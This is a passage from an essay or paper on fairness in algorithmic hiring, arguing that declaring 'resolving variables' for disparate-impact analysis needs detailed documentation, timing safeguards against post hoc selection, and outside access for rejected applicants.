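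The usual reply is that people can challenge a declared list. An employer that trains an ordinary predictor in practice accepts every difference in its data without saying so. If it has to list "manager's rating" as a resolving variable, someone can ask how managers arrive at their ratings. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in similar terms in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and warns that employers may be unable to explain why their systems reject people.

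The reply is a good one, provided that outsiders know enough to disagree. A bare list of variables doesn't tell them much. The institution would also need to record:

- who chose the variables, when they did so and which affected groups they consulted
- why the group difference in each resolving variable is acceptable, and how well the variable predicts the outcome within each group
- the parity gap, calibration and accuracy with each variable on the list and with it off
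- separate estimates for the allowed and forbidden paths, so that an allowed gap can't hide a forbidden one
- the alternatives it tested and its reasons for rejecting them.

The timing of the choice matters because ten candidate variables allow 1,024 different lists, and an institution that chooses after seeing the results can pick the most profitable one and then write reasons for it. The Causal Cards described earlier would cover the graph and its uncertainties, but they have no entry for why a path is legitimate.

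Someone outside the institution also needs access to these records and a way to force an answer, and a rejected applicant rarely has either. Now that the EEOC has stopped pursuing most of these charges, an applicant may have to sue to find out which variables the employer allowed.
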